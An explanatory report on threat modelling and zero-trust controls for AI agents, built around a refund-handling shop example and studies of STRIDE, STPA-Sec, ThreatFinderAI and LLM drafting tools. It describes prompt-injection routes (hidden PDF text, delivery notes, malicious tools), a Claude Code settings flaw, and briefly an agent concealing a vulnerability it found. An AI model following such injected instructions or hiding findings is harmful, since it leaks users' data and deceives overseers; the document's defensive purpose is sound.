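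A scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners shows why the search across layers matters. Planning, retrieval and execution agents hand tasks to one another with little validation. A small coordination flaw makes them replan repeatedly, and the extra tool calls strain the system's resources until parts of the system fail. The agents start producing made-up outputs, which other agents treat as correct. One of them then selects a malicious tool, which sends back harmful instructions, compromises another agent and gains access to sensitive documents.

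In MAESTRO's terms, the problem passes through the framework, infrastructure, model, ecosystem and data layers. A reviewer who checked each layer separately might reasonably approve all five. This makes the cross-layer step the most valuable part of the method, but also the hardest to do systematically, because seven layers make 21 pairs and the scenario involves a chain of five layers.

The layers are useful as an inventory, especially when different teams or suppliers own different parts. They would be excessive for the shop's finished design, where a model fills in a two-field form. They also describe technology, so a business rule such as the daily limit on refunds doesn't clearly belong in any of them.

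### Starting from losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where researchers treat accidents as failures of control. A system can cause a loss even when every component works, because someone or something gave a command that was wrong for the circumstances. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended STPA to security as STPA-Sec. They wanted security, operations and subject experts to focus on the system states that make a loss possible, instead of starting with the attackers.

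Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, sets out four steps:

1. **Define losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome the organisation finds unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under bad enough conditions, and that designers can do something about.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who or what can give each command and what feedback comes back. It includes managers and operators as well as software. Each controller acts on a "process model", its beliefs about whatever it controls.
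3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team considers what happens if the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** Perhaps the controller believed something false, received wrong feedback, or sent a command that never arrived. STPA-Sec adds deliberate interference to these causes.

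The team turns the results into constraints, requirements and test cases, and can trace each one back to a loss.

The shop's double payment fitted no STRIDE category, but it is a typical STPA finding. No confirmation arrives, so the agent wrongly treats the first payment as failed and repeats the command.

The technique would also have exposed a gap in the shop's list of unacceptable outcomes, which includes paying too much but not failing to pay customers what it owes them. Thomas counts failure of the system's purpose as a loss, so for a hospital pump that delivers painkillers, one loss is that the patient's pain continues. Benninghoff (2016) does much the same for a simple banking application, listing failure to receive deposits as a hazard alongside unintended payments and exposed data.

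Asking what happens when the refund command does not come reveals a problem with the £1,000 daily limit. The shop's 240 small refunds a week average £20 each, or about £690 a day. On an average day, seven false claims of £45 would use up the rest of the limit, and customers with genuine claims would have to wait for staff. The limit protects the shop from theft, but it also lets a troublemaker easily delay other people's refunds. The shop could set a smaller limit per customer, or at least ensure staff can clear the queue.

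*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent with three tools, for listing events, changing them and sending email. In its example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a meeting with a colleague. With no attacker involved and every tool working correctly, the agent moves the meeting and discloses the reason when it notifies the invitees.

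Doshi and colleagues begin with everyone the agent affects, including the other people at the meeting. They list what each person values and turn each value into a possible loss. The possible losses in this example are the user's privacy and the other people's timely notice of changes. They derive two requirements from these losses, one to keep private information out of emails and one to tell everyone promptly about changes.

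A model might not follow such requirements, so Doshi and colleagues rewrite them as rules that software outside the agent can enforce. The first rule keeps an event's details private from anyone not invited to it. The second requires an email to every attendee directly after each change. A conservative version of the first rule would ban all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent presumably has to list events to notice a clash, so this version would block the emails that the second rule requires. Finding this conflict on paper takes much less work than finding it after release.

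Doshi and colleagues then checked a formal model of the agent with Alloy, a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and email the participants under the rules. This result covers only the formal model, as they had not yet built the software to intercept a real agent's tool calls. That software would depend on accurate labels for which data is private and which tools can send data out.

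STPA's main drawback is the amount of work it takes. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a small system with five components and 20 control actions, which could yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same rate, the shop's three agent commands (look up an order, pay a refund, send an email) would yield 12 unsafe control actions and 48 loss scenarios, which a team could work through in a few days. A language model may help with the routine part. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found language models effective at exploring problems with a similar checklist, with people reviewing the results.

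STPA-Sec can show that an agent might act on a false belief, but an analyst still has to know that white text in a PDF could create one. Because the diagram follows commands, an analyst may also overlook an attacker who copies the model weights from a server. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* addresses the second problem by building the analysis around data flows.

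ASD's ACSC and its partners consider component-level analysis insufficient for agents and recommend applying STPA and STPA-Sec to both planned systems and those already in use. This advice appears in a chapter on future risks and developing better standards, which suggests they regard using these methods on agents as promising but not yet established.

### What the catalogues contain

NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2019 draft was meant to give researchers and standards bodies a common vocabulary, and that is still its main use. For example, a team can use it to settle whether two people are talking about the same attack. The March 2025 edition separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as language models. It classifies attacks by life cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

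ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, records what attackers do. It borrows the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Its tactics are an attacker's aims, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and its techniques are ways of achieving them. Its case studies show how attackers or researchers combined several techniques. This makes ATLAS the best of these catalogues for designing a realistic test, because an attack on the shop would also take several steps.

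OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, has separate top-ten lists for language-model applications and for agents. The first includes prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. The second includes attacks that redirect an agent's goal, corrupt its memory or exploit poorly secured communication between agents. These lists are the quickest of the catalogues to read and include practical defences, but ten entries cannot cover every threat.

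| Catalogue | Edition | Scope | Structure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | E2025, March 2025 | Attacks on predictive and generative models | Taxonomy by system type, life-cycle stage, and attacker's goal, access and knowledge | Mainly published research |
| MITRE ATLAS | Successive numbered releases | Attackers' behaviour towards AI systems | Tactics, techniques and case studies | Real incidents, red-team exercises and research |
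| OWASP list for language-model applications | 2025, published November 2024 | Software built around a language model | Ten risks with examples and defences | Mainly practitioners' judgement |
| OWASP list for agentic applications | 2026, published December 2025 | Agents that plan and use tools | Ten risks with examples and defences | Practitioners' judgement, supported by incidents |

How a team should use an entry depends on the evidence behind it. A research paper can prove that an attack is possible without showing that anyone has tried it outside a laboratory. An incident proves that someone has, but incident collections miss attacks that victims never noticed or reported. The shop can't get a probability for its risk table from either source.

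ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that OWASP's 2025 list for language models and ATLAS concentrate on weaknesses of the models, so they may miss attacks specific to agents. They don't mention OWASP's agentic list in this warning, although it exists largely to fill that gap, and they include it only in the guidance's further reading. The guidance's appendix recommends threat modelling with "OWASP Top 10:2025", a third OWASP list, which covers web application security. A team that followed this advice literally would have a sound list for the shop's website but very little on prompt injection.

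Shostack asked in January 2020 for AI threat lists to have names and version numbers so that people could discuss them precisely. A threat model should record the catalogue and edition it used. None of the four catalogues is likely to include the shop's problem with the daily refund limit, because that threat depends on a number the shop chose.

### Does STRIDE suffice for AI?

Practitioners have disagreed since at least 2020 about how well STRIDE suits machine learning. Much of the argument concerns adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, like the noise on Microsoft's X-ray image. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack doubted that untrained analysts would find such attacks with STRIDE. Later that year, a post on Embrace The Red reported that most attacks on machine learning map easily to STRIDE's categories. Mauri and Damiani went further and built a whole method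 on such a mapping.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Shostack was talking about finding threats, while the other two were mainly concerned with classifying them. He accepted that changing an X-ray image is tampering, and he was trying out the idea of teaching AI attacks as subsets of STRIDE. He left open whether that would work better than a new set of categories.

STRIDE's six categories are broad enough to hold most attacks on AI systems. Keeping one scheme is also practical, because the same engineers have to deal with stolen passwords and poisoned data, and a company that runs two separate processes may leave gaps between them.

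Perturbations, however, are hard to classify under STRIDE. Embrace The Red reports having trouble with them and settles on spoofing, because the attacker tricks the algorithm, but the post's appendix lists them under tampering. Mauri and Damiani describe attackers who stealthily modify raw data, yet they omit tampering from their list of threats to raw data, which covers spoofing, disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

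The label matters because it suggests a defence, usually authentication for spoofing and a signature or an access rule for tampering. These don't help if a customer logs in to their own account and uploads a photograph they have subtly altered, because the customer is allowed to send the file and nobody changed it in transit. The weakness is in what the model learned, so the defences have to include testing the model with altered images, limiting how many attempts one person gets and restricting what happens after the model gives a wrong answer.

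Shostack's doubt is therefore the more important of the two points for a team about to start work. An analyst who already knows about perturbations can fit them into STRIDE, but one who doesn't will not get the idea from the word "tampering". A fairly easy remedy is to keep STRIDE and have somebody read a suitable catalogue before the session. Experiments, including tests of tools such as ThreatFinderAI, are needed to measure how much this preparation improves the results.

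### Matching the method to the project

A small team should start with one method and one catalogue, and add another only for a threat that the first pair handles badly. The more a system can do without a person's approval, the more reason the team has to examine its commands as well as its data. For a single agent, the team can save effort by applying STPA-Sec only to commands that spend money, disclose information or are hard to undo.

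| Project | Method | Catalogue | Extra question for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier, such as one that sorts photographs of damaged goods | STRIDE-AI | NIST AI 100-2, with the Berryville risks as a second check | Can someone with every right to submit an input alter it to get the answer they want? |
| An assistant that answers questions from company documents | STRIDE on a data-flow diagram | OWASP's list for language-model applications | Who wrote each document, and may this user read it? |
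| A single agent with tools | STRIDE on a data-flow diagram, then STPA-Sec for the most consequential commands | OWASP's list for agentic applications, with ATLAS for designing tests | What happens if the agent gives this command twice, too late or never? |
| Several cooperating agents | MAESTRO for an inventory, then STPA-Sec for the commands that agents give one another | OWASP's list for agentic applications, with ATLAS for designing tests | Which agent checks what another agent tells it, and what happens if the answer is wrong? |

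## How well does threat modelling find real problems?

The advice in that table comes from reasoning about the methods. Researchers have measured only a few of these methods, mostly with small groups. In the most detailed study, people using STRIDE listed few false threats but missed most of the real ones.

### Precision and recall

Researchers usually score a threat list on precision, the share of listed threats that are real, and recall, the share of real threats that are listed. If a design has 20 real threats and a team lists ten threats, eight of which are real, the team's precision is 8/10, or 80%, and its recall is 8/20, or 40%.

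An expert can count the false alarms by checking the team's ten entries, but counting the missed threats requires knowing all 20, and nobody has a complete list for a real system. Researchers therefore compare the team's work with a reference list, which may come from a catalogue, a panel of experts or a set of known flaws. The recall figure is only as reliable as that list. If somebody later discovers ten more threats in the same design, the team's recall drops to 8/30, or 27%, while its precision stays at 80%.

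### Studies of ordinary software

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students using STRIDE on a digital publishing system for newspapers. The main results come from the first two years, when 41 students worked in ten teams. On average, a team spent 25 person-hours, found 21 correct threats, raised 5 false alarms and missed 39 threats. Precision averaged 81% and recall 36%. The students found 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 counting the time spent writing them up.

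In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls. They found 0.5 correct threats an hour, with a precision of 76% and a recall of 31%. The pattern was the same, but four teams are too few to prove much.

The reference list came from the catalogue the students had used. Two experts decided which of its threats applied to the system, and counted a threat as missed if a team never illustrated it. A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, so a real threat outside the catalogue would have counted as a false alarm. The recall figure therefore measures how many of the catalogue's applicable threats the students found, which is not quite the same as how many of the system's real problems they found.

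The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, but Scandariato and colleagues suspect the students didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that considered the search harder tended to find more threats.

*The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, USENIX Security 2018) studied professionals working on their own systems. The researchers trained 25 employees of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers, in Center of Gravity, a method adapted from military planning. Each person identifies the asset their work most depends on, asks what could disable it and plans defences. After an hour's class, the participants took 37 minutes on average to apply the method to their own jobs. They proposed 147 defensive measures in total. By their own account, 33% were new, 31% improved on existing defences and 36% were already in place.

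Two of the agency's leaders judged the results. They accepted 23 of the 25 threat descriptions and thought 24 of the 25 plans would work, although "somewhat likely" was enough to pass. They also found nine plans too vague to carry out. These figures resemble precision, but the study has no equivalent of recall because nobody listed the threats that the staff should have found.

Stevens and colleagues reviewed the agency's records after 120 days. Multi-factor login, which participants had recommended, had stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. New sensors on 1,331 previously unmonitored machines had detected 541 intrusion attempts. The agency had also followed a suggestion to invite outside researchers to look for flaws, and the researchers found three in a public web server within 24 hours.

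These benefits are real, but they are only indirect evidence about threat modelling, which did not itself find the three flaws. There was also no comparison group, and experienced staff who spent two hours discussing weaknesses without any method might have asked for multi-factor login too. But the agency had been following the usual compliance standards and still lacked these measures, so something about the exercise evidently helped.

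### ThreatFinderAI

ThreatFinderAI is an open-source tool that does some of the catalogue reading for a team designing an AI system. Sharif (2023), in *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems*, built a prototype for a bachelor's thesis in Zurich. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, describe the later version, which works like this:

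1. The user names the most important asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. The user draws the system with a library of 72 symbols for AI assets, such as training data or a pre-trained model. Each symbol carries a label that software can read.
3. The tool extracts the assets from the drawing and looks them up in MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and a report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
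4. It lists the matching threats and highlights those that affect the chosen asset or property. The user decides which ones apply.
5. It suggests countermeasures for the threats that the user keeps.
6. If the user estimates how often something could go wrong and what it would cost, the tool runs 100,000 simulations and shows the range of possible losses.

The lookup doesn't use a language model, so the tool can't find a threat that is missing from its catalogues. It also depends on the user drawing every asset.

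In the first evaluation, four experts analysed a platform for sharing and training models on clinical data and listed 44 threats. Seven people without security expertise then used the tool to analyse the same platform. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, identified every relevant threat.

The tool's collection of 96 threats already included all 44, so a participant who was offered all 96 and accepted every one would have had 100% recall and 46% precision (44/96). Von der Assen and colleagues note that users still had to discard less relevant threats, but give no precision figure. Nobody did the task without the tool. The experiment shows that some laypeople can recognise relevant threats when software offers them, but it doesn't show that the tool finds threats experts would miss.

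The second evaluation was a case study at a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The firm chose confidentiality as its goal and customer data as its key asset. An architect drew a diagram of the system, and the tool identified ten assets, four of which mattered for confidentiality. It suggested six threats to the customer data. The architect set aside three that arise only while developing a model and one that the firm already faced. The remaining two were customer data leaking through the prompt and sensitive or copyrighted text appearing in a letter. The suggested countermeasures included removing names before the text reached the model and having someone review each letter.

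This filtering made the list manageable, but it may also have hidden the risk of prompt injection, which is not among the final threats. The architect did not examine the case files further because they came from another company. Text from those files presumably enters the prompt, so they are an obvious route for prompt injection.

The firm's experts also estimated that a data leak might drive customers away zero to five times in ten years, costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. The tool calculated an expected loss of about 1.8 million francs from these ranges. Multiplying their midpoints gives only 750,000 francs (2.5 × 300,000), so the result depends heavily on how the simulation converts ranges into probabilities. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that the threat list is complete or that the loss estimates are correct. The case study shows that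 the tool can structure a discussion, but it did not test whether the remaining threats were the ones most likely to hurt the firm.

A study by outside researchers was less favourable. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied ThreatFinderAI and two other methods to one company's software, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They checked the results against the nine relevant risks in OWASP's top ten for language-model applications.

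| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption (running up costs or exhausting capacity) | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

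ThreatFinderAI covered everything on one reference list and four of the nine categories on another. The researchers left a category blank when the match was unclear, which may have lowered the scores slightly. All three methods missed excessive agency, which is worrying for a team building an agent because most of the support shop's worst threats came from an agent with too much access.

Seven of the company's developers also rated the methods and liked ThreatFinderAI best. They had read a report on the results but had not used the tools, so their ratings are weak evidence of what everyday use would be like. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests that even an incomplete list can teach a team something.

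### Language models as drafters

A language model can draft threats from a system description in minutes, without anyone having to draw a diagram first. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test so far. It used two applications deliberately built with flaws for training purposes, a cloud service with 7 known flaws and a banking application with 63. The researchers therefore had a reference list of real problems.

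ThreMoLIA's developers compared their tool, which combines GPT-5 with several threat catalogues, with Microsoft's rule-based threat-modelling tool. ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of the 70 flaws (93%), against 39 (56%) for Microsoft's tool. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support, while ThreMoLIA, at its best, found all of them.

ThreMoLIA's 93% includes a merged result from two configurations given extra documentation about the bank. Without it, ThreMoLIA covered 53 of the 70 flaws (76%), which is the fairer comparison and still a clear lead. GPT-5 may also have seen these public applications during training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk.

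The larger problem is that the score doesn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would reach 100%. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, and that ThreMoLIA automatically removes threats its model has invented. Both points are reasonable, but another language model does the removing. The study doesn't report how many invented threats get through, and someone on the team still has to read the threats that remain.

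*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet against a broader reference list of 745 known threats from 24 system descriptions. The models suggested some plausible threats that were not on the list, which illustrates that any reference list may be incomplete. Overall, though, their work lacked the depth and reliability of an expert's.

*ThreatForest* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to draw attack trees, which show the steps an attacker could take towards a goal. A panel of language models scored the trees, and a judge from a different model family came within one point of the panel's score in 97.6% of cases. This is weak evidence that human experts would agree with the scores, because the models could easily all miss the same thing. The paper acknowledges this risk, and also that the models could invent threats or attack steps that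 don't apply to the system, so its design gives human experts the final say.

Other studies gave models the easier task of sorting known threats into STRIDE categories. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) gave five models the names of six network threats. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight models in 52 configurations on threats to 5G networks. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable, and some answers were invalid. A model that can't sort threats dependably may still be good at suggesting them, so these results don't show whether it would be useful for drafting.

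Newer models have replaced most of those in these tests and may well find more threats. For now, the evidence supports having the team write its own list first, then using a language model to produce a second one, with somebody checking each suggestion against the diagram. If the team starts from the model's draft, people may just edit it and never look for what is missing.

### Long lists, uneven teams and hidden behaviour

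Critics of threat modelling often complain that checklists produce long, generic lists, and they are right about the length. An element-by-element search of the students' fairly small diagrams would have produced 214 threats on average. The teams avoided this by describing each type of threat once instead of repeating it for every data flow. About four-fifths of the threats they recorded were correct, so the main problem with a long list is probably that minor threats take attention away from serious ones.

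Considering risk early seems to help people find high-priority threats. In an industrial case study, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (*Finding Security Threats That Matter*, 2019) found that participants who assessed risk first identified twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last. The latter group found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. However, the researchers found no difference in how productively the two groups discovered high-priority threats.

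Threat descriptions can also be too generic to be useful. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti conclude in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a useful description points to the design flaw, proposes a remedy, explains why the threat matters and fits the particular system. "Prompt injection may occur" meets none of these criteria. A more useful description, which meets most of them, is "A delivery note can make the agent email other customers' orders, so keep order records out of the prompt."

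Another objection, supported by strong evidence, is that the results depend on who takes part. The best student team found 53 correct threats and missed 2, while the weakest found 8 and missed 52. Both had the same training and worked from small diagrams, and the hours a team spent did not predict how many threats it found. In New York, 16 of the 18 technicians named a digital tool as their most critical asset, whereas 4 of the 6 support staff named something like funding, policies or personal relationships.

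The usual response is to invite people with different jobs, and the New York result supports this. A team can also have two groups make separate lists and then merge them. For the test bank, one ThreMoLIA configuration found 54 flaws and another found 52. Together they found 58, 48 of them on both lists.

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many threats both missed. The second configuration found 48 of the first one's 54 flaws, or 89%. If it had found 89% of all the flaws, there would be about 58 in total, and the merged list would be complete. There were actually 63. The estimate was too low because both configurations tended to miss the same flaws, as people with similar training probably will too. A small overlap is therefore a clear sign that many threats remain, but a large one is only weak evidence that the merged list is nearly complete.

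A diagram cannot show behaviour that emerges only when the model runs, and this is the objection to threat modelling that applies most directly to AI. The shop's diagram shows that a delivery note reaches the prompt, but not how often the model will follow instructions in the note.

The best reply is to base red-team tests of the running system on the threat model. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), an earlier paper on the drafting tool, cites researchers who used threat models to guide successful attacks on language models in an electricity grid and on an application built with ChatGPT. For the shop's single-agent design, a tester could hide instructions in a test customer's delivery note, run the agent 200 times with the instructions worded differently, and count the emails that contain another customer's order.

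If none of the 200 runs leaks anything, the true leak rate could still be about 1.5%, because a system that fails that often will pass 200 independent tests about one time in 20. Real attackers will also try wordings that the tester did not. This is a good reason to prefer the split design, in which the model never sees the delivery note.

Red-teaming can also reveal threats that the threat model missed. If a tester causes a harmful result that matches no entry on the list, the team should add one. But tests based only on the threat model will have the same gaps. A tester working from ThreatFinderAI's results for the market-report system would have had no reason to test for excessive agency. Some testers should therefore attack the system before they read the threat model.

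### What nobody has measured

None of these studies compares AI projects that began with threat modelling to similar projects that did not, or follows an AI system into use to see whether its threat model predicted the incidents that occurred. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also say that practical evaluations of AI threat-modelling methods are limited.

The nearest thing to a comparison comes from ordinary software. In the third year of their study, Scandariato and colleagues had four teams write login and access requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first, no team specified how users would prove their identity, although the task asked for it. After using STRIDE, the teams required hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and encrypted connections for login details. However, they were looking at the same system for a second time, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

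A proper experiment would give several similar teams the same brief for an AI system and have half of them model threats before building. The other teams would get the same number of hours for any security work they chose, and one red team would attack all the finished systems without knowing which teams had modelled threats. Without equal hours, the threat-modelling teams might do better just because they spent longer on security.

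## What does zero trust require each time an agent acts?

In the shop's final design, the model only reads tickets, and ordinary code decides whether to pay a refund. Zero trust extends this arrangement to everything an agent does. Each tool call becomes a request that software outside the model allows or refuses, using rules the model cannot change. Darapaneni and colleagues describe this as moving the enforcement point to the tool call.

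NIST's tenets let one decision cover a whole session, which suits an employee who opens a few files in an hour. An agent can make hundreds of calls in the same time, and something it reads halfway through may change what it does next. Valente and Zalewski (2026), in *Beyond Zero*, therefore propose a separate decision for each action on each piece of data. Both work on security at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and they present the design as an extension of BeyondCorp. Applied to agents in this way, the seven tenets become rules like these:

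| Tenet | Rule for an agent | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Every data source and service needs protection | Every tool, document collection and memory has its own rule, and the agent cannot use anything without one | Order lookups, refunds and email templates each have a rule |
| Location earns no trust | A call from the internal network or from another agent gets the same check as any other | A request from an add-on faces the same rules as one from the ticket software |
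| Access covers one resource for one session | Permission covers one action for one task | A "yes" covers one item on one ticket |
| The decision depends on circumstances | The check considers the task, the user and earlier actions | The check includes the customer's past refunds |
| The organisation monitors every device and program | The check confirms that the agent is running the approved model, instructions and tools | A new model version cannot request refunds until it passes the 200 hostile tickets |
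| Checks come before access and recur | The check runs before every call, and no earlier "yes" carries over | Ten refunds need ten decisions |
| The organisation learns from what it records | Staff use the log of decisions to revise the rules | Finance reviews the limits every month |

Developers need to take care to keep the rules out of the model's reach when an agent works on files that strangers wrote. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. InfoQ (2026) reported a flaw in which Claude Code read the project's settings before the user had answered, so a settings file in someone else's project could define a command that ran at start-up. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code wait for the user's decision before reading the settings. The shop avoids the problem by storing its refund rules where neither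 the model nor the ticket software can change them.

### One refund and the policy behind it

The shop's refund code has two parts. A gateway, which alone can use the payment credentials, is the enforcement point. A separate program that applies the refund policy is the decision point. A simple refund goes like this:

1. A customer logs in, picks an £18 lunchbox from a recent order and writes that the lid arrived cracked.
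2. The model reads the message and fills in its form. The reason is "arrived damaged", and the customer wants a refund.
3. The ticket software looks up the price and sends the gateway a request to refund £18 to the original card, along with the ticket number.
4. The gateway freezes the details of the request and passes them to the decision point.
5. The decision point collects the facts it needs from the shop's records and applies the policy.
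6. It allows the refund, sets aside £18 of the day's limit and logs which rule it applied.
7. The gateway pays exactly the refund that the decision point approved.

The freezing in step 4 follows Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare. Without it, a faulty or hostile program could get approval for £18 and then send £180. Setting the money aside before payment stops requests that arrive together from exceeding the day's limit. Otherwise, if the shop has £20 left for the day, two simultaneous £18 requests could both pass.

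The decision point uses five main inputs:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Agent | The credential that arrives with the request |
| User | The customer's login session |
| Ticket | The ticket system, which shows whether the ticket is open and whose it is |
| Amount | The request, compared with the price in the order database |
| Past refunds | The shop's record of refunds for the item, the customer and the day |

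None of these facts depends on the model's reading of the ticket. If the model supplied the amount, a persuasive message might get it to report £49 for an £18 lunchbox. Silverlock similarly argues that checks that try to infer an agent's intent can help in judging risk, but that an attacker can influence the result through the same text that misleads the agent.

The whole policy is short enough for the head of finance to read and correct.

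**Refuse the request if:**

1. the agent is not on the approved list, or the ticket is not open;
2. the order does not belong to the customer who is logged in;
3. the amount is more than the customer paid for the item; or
4. the money would go anywhere except the original card.

**Send it to a member of staff if:**

5. the shop has already refunded the item;
6. automatic refunds on the order would exceed £50;
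7. automatic refunds to the customer would exceed £100 in 90 days;
8. automatic refunds for the day would exceed £1,000; or
9. any fact that these rules need is missing.

**Otherwise, pay it.**

| Request | Relevant facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket software requests £18 for a lunchbox | The ticket is open, the order is the customer's own, the customer has had no refunds in 90 days, and the shop has paid out £412 today | Allowed, which brings the day's total to £430 |
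| A scheduling add-on requests £30 to a new card | The add-on is not on the approved list, and there is no open ticket | Refused under rule 1 |
| The ticket software requests £45 for a kettle | The order is the customer's own, but the customer has had £70 in automatic refunds in the past 90 days | Sent to staff under rule 7, because the total would be £115 |

Rule 7 is new. Without it, one customer with seven orders could use up the daily limit with seven false claims of £45. Under rule 7, each customer can make only two such claims in 90 days, so a troublemaker would need four accounts. A single false claim about an £18 lunchbox still passes every rule.

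### Why a check at start-up fails

In the support-ticket scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, the attacker who takes over a scheduling add-on succeeds because the agent relies on permissions it stored at start-up. Suppose the agent starts at nine o'clock and saves the access system's confirmation that it may use the refund function. At eleven, the attacker takes over the add-on and has the agent request a £30 refund to a new card. The saved confirmation is still accurate, but the access system had not checked whether the agent could send £30 to that card, because the request did not exist at nine.

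Stored permission also makes a mistake slower to correct. If the security team discovers an attack and withdraws the agent's access, the stored permission keeps working until the agent checks again.

The agencies describe a similar failure involving a procurement agent. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates these permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Checking only the agent's identity before each payment would not help, because the agent would pass every time. The check also has to cover the particular contract, amount and recipient.

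An organisation can check every action without writing new rules or recalculating every fact each time. SANS, which provides security training, recommends comparing each action with the scope the organisation set when it introduced the agent, even though that scope may be months old. Valente and Zalewski prepare slow-changing facts in advance, such as which team a person works in and how sensitive a document is. The shop could likewise safely store the date a customer opened an account, but the total of that customer's refunds must be current, and the final approval should always expire with the request.

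### The joint guidance of May 2026

Six agencies wrote the joint guidance, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency. They sort the risks of agents into five categories. Checking each action helps with some of these much more than others.

| Risk category | Example from the guidance | What a check on each action can do |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person using it | Limit each lookup to that person's meetings |
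| Design and configuration | A list of permitted commands is out of date | Very little, if the check uses the same list |
| Behaviour | An agent finds a vulnerability and conceals it | Nothing, because there is no action to check |
| Structural | Someone publishes a malicious tool under a name similar to a genuine one | Refuse any tool that is not on the approved list |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it | Record who requested the payment and which rule allowed it, but not why the agents chose it |

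The agencies recommend a central policy decision point that allows or denies every action. The security team can then change a rule or withdraw an agent's access in one place, instead of finding every tool that has its own copy of the permissions.

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This doesn't fit well with other parts of their guidance, which recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes and add a person for high stakes. These approvals are partly a precaution against an agent approved for low-risk work moving into riskier work by itself. The agencies probably also expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise.

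Approval by several agents is a weaker safeguard if they use the same model and read the same malicious ticket, because they may all make the same mistake, much as the two ThreMoLIA configurations missed many of the same flaws. The agencies also want models to consider how trustworthy their data sources are. This is a reasonable extra precaution, but it depends on the model's judgement. The agencies give no figures for how well any of these controls works, so their guidance is best read as informed advice.

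### Microsoft's and Anthropic's frameworks

Microsoft's *New tools and guidance*, a post from around March 2026, applies three principles to AI: verify explicitly, use least privilege and assume that a breach will happen. It covers the whole life of a system, from data collection and training to an agent's behaviour. Much of the practical detail is in a workshop with 700 security controls in 116 groups. These include ordinary controls for identities, devices and networks, so the total does not measure how much work AI adds. Microsoft also planned to release an automated assessment of AI controls in summer 2026.

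Anthropic's guide is narrower than Microsoft's workshop. *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), the post that introduced the guide in May, describes a framework for agents with three tiers of controls and eight phases of implementation. An organisation reviewing all its security would get more from the workshop, while a team with one agent and a limited budget would find the tiers more useful for deciding what to do first.

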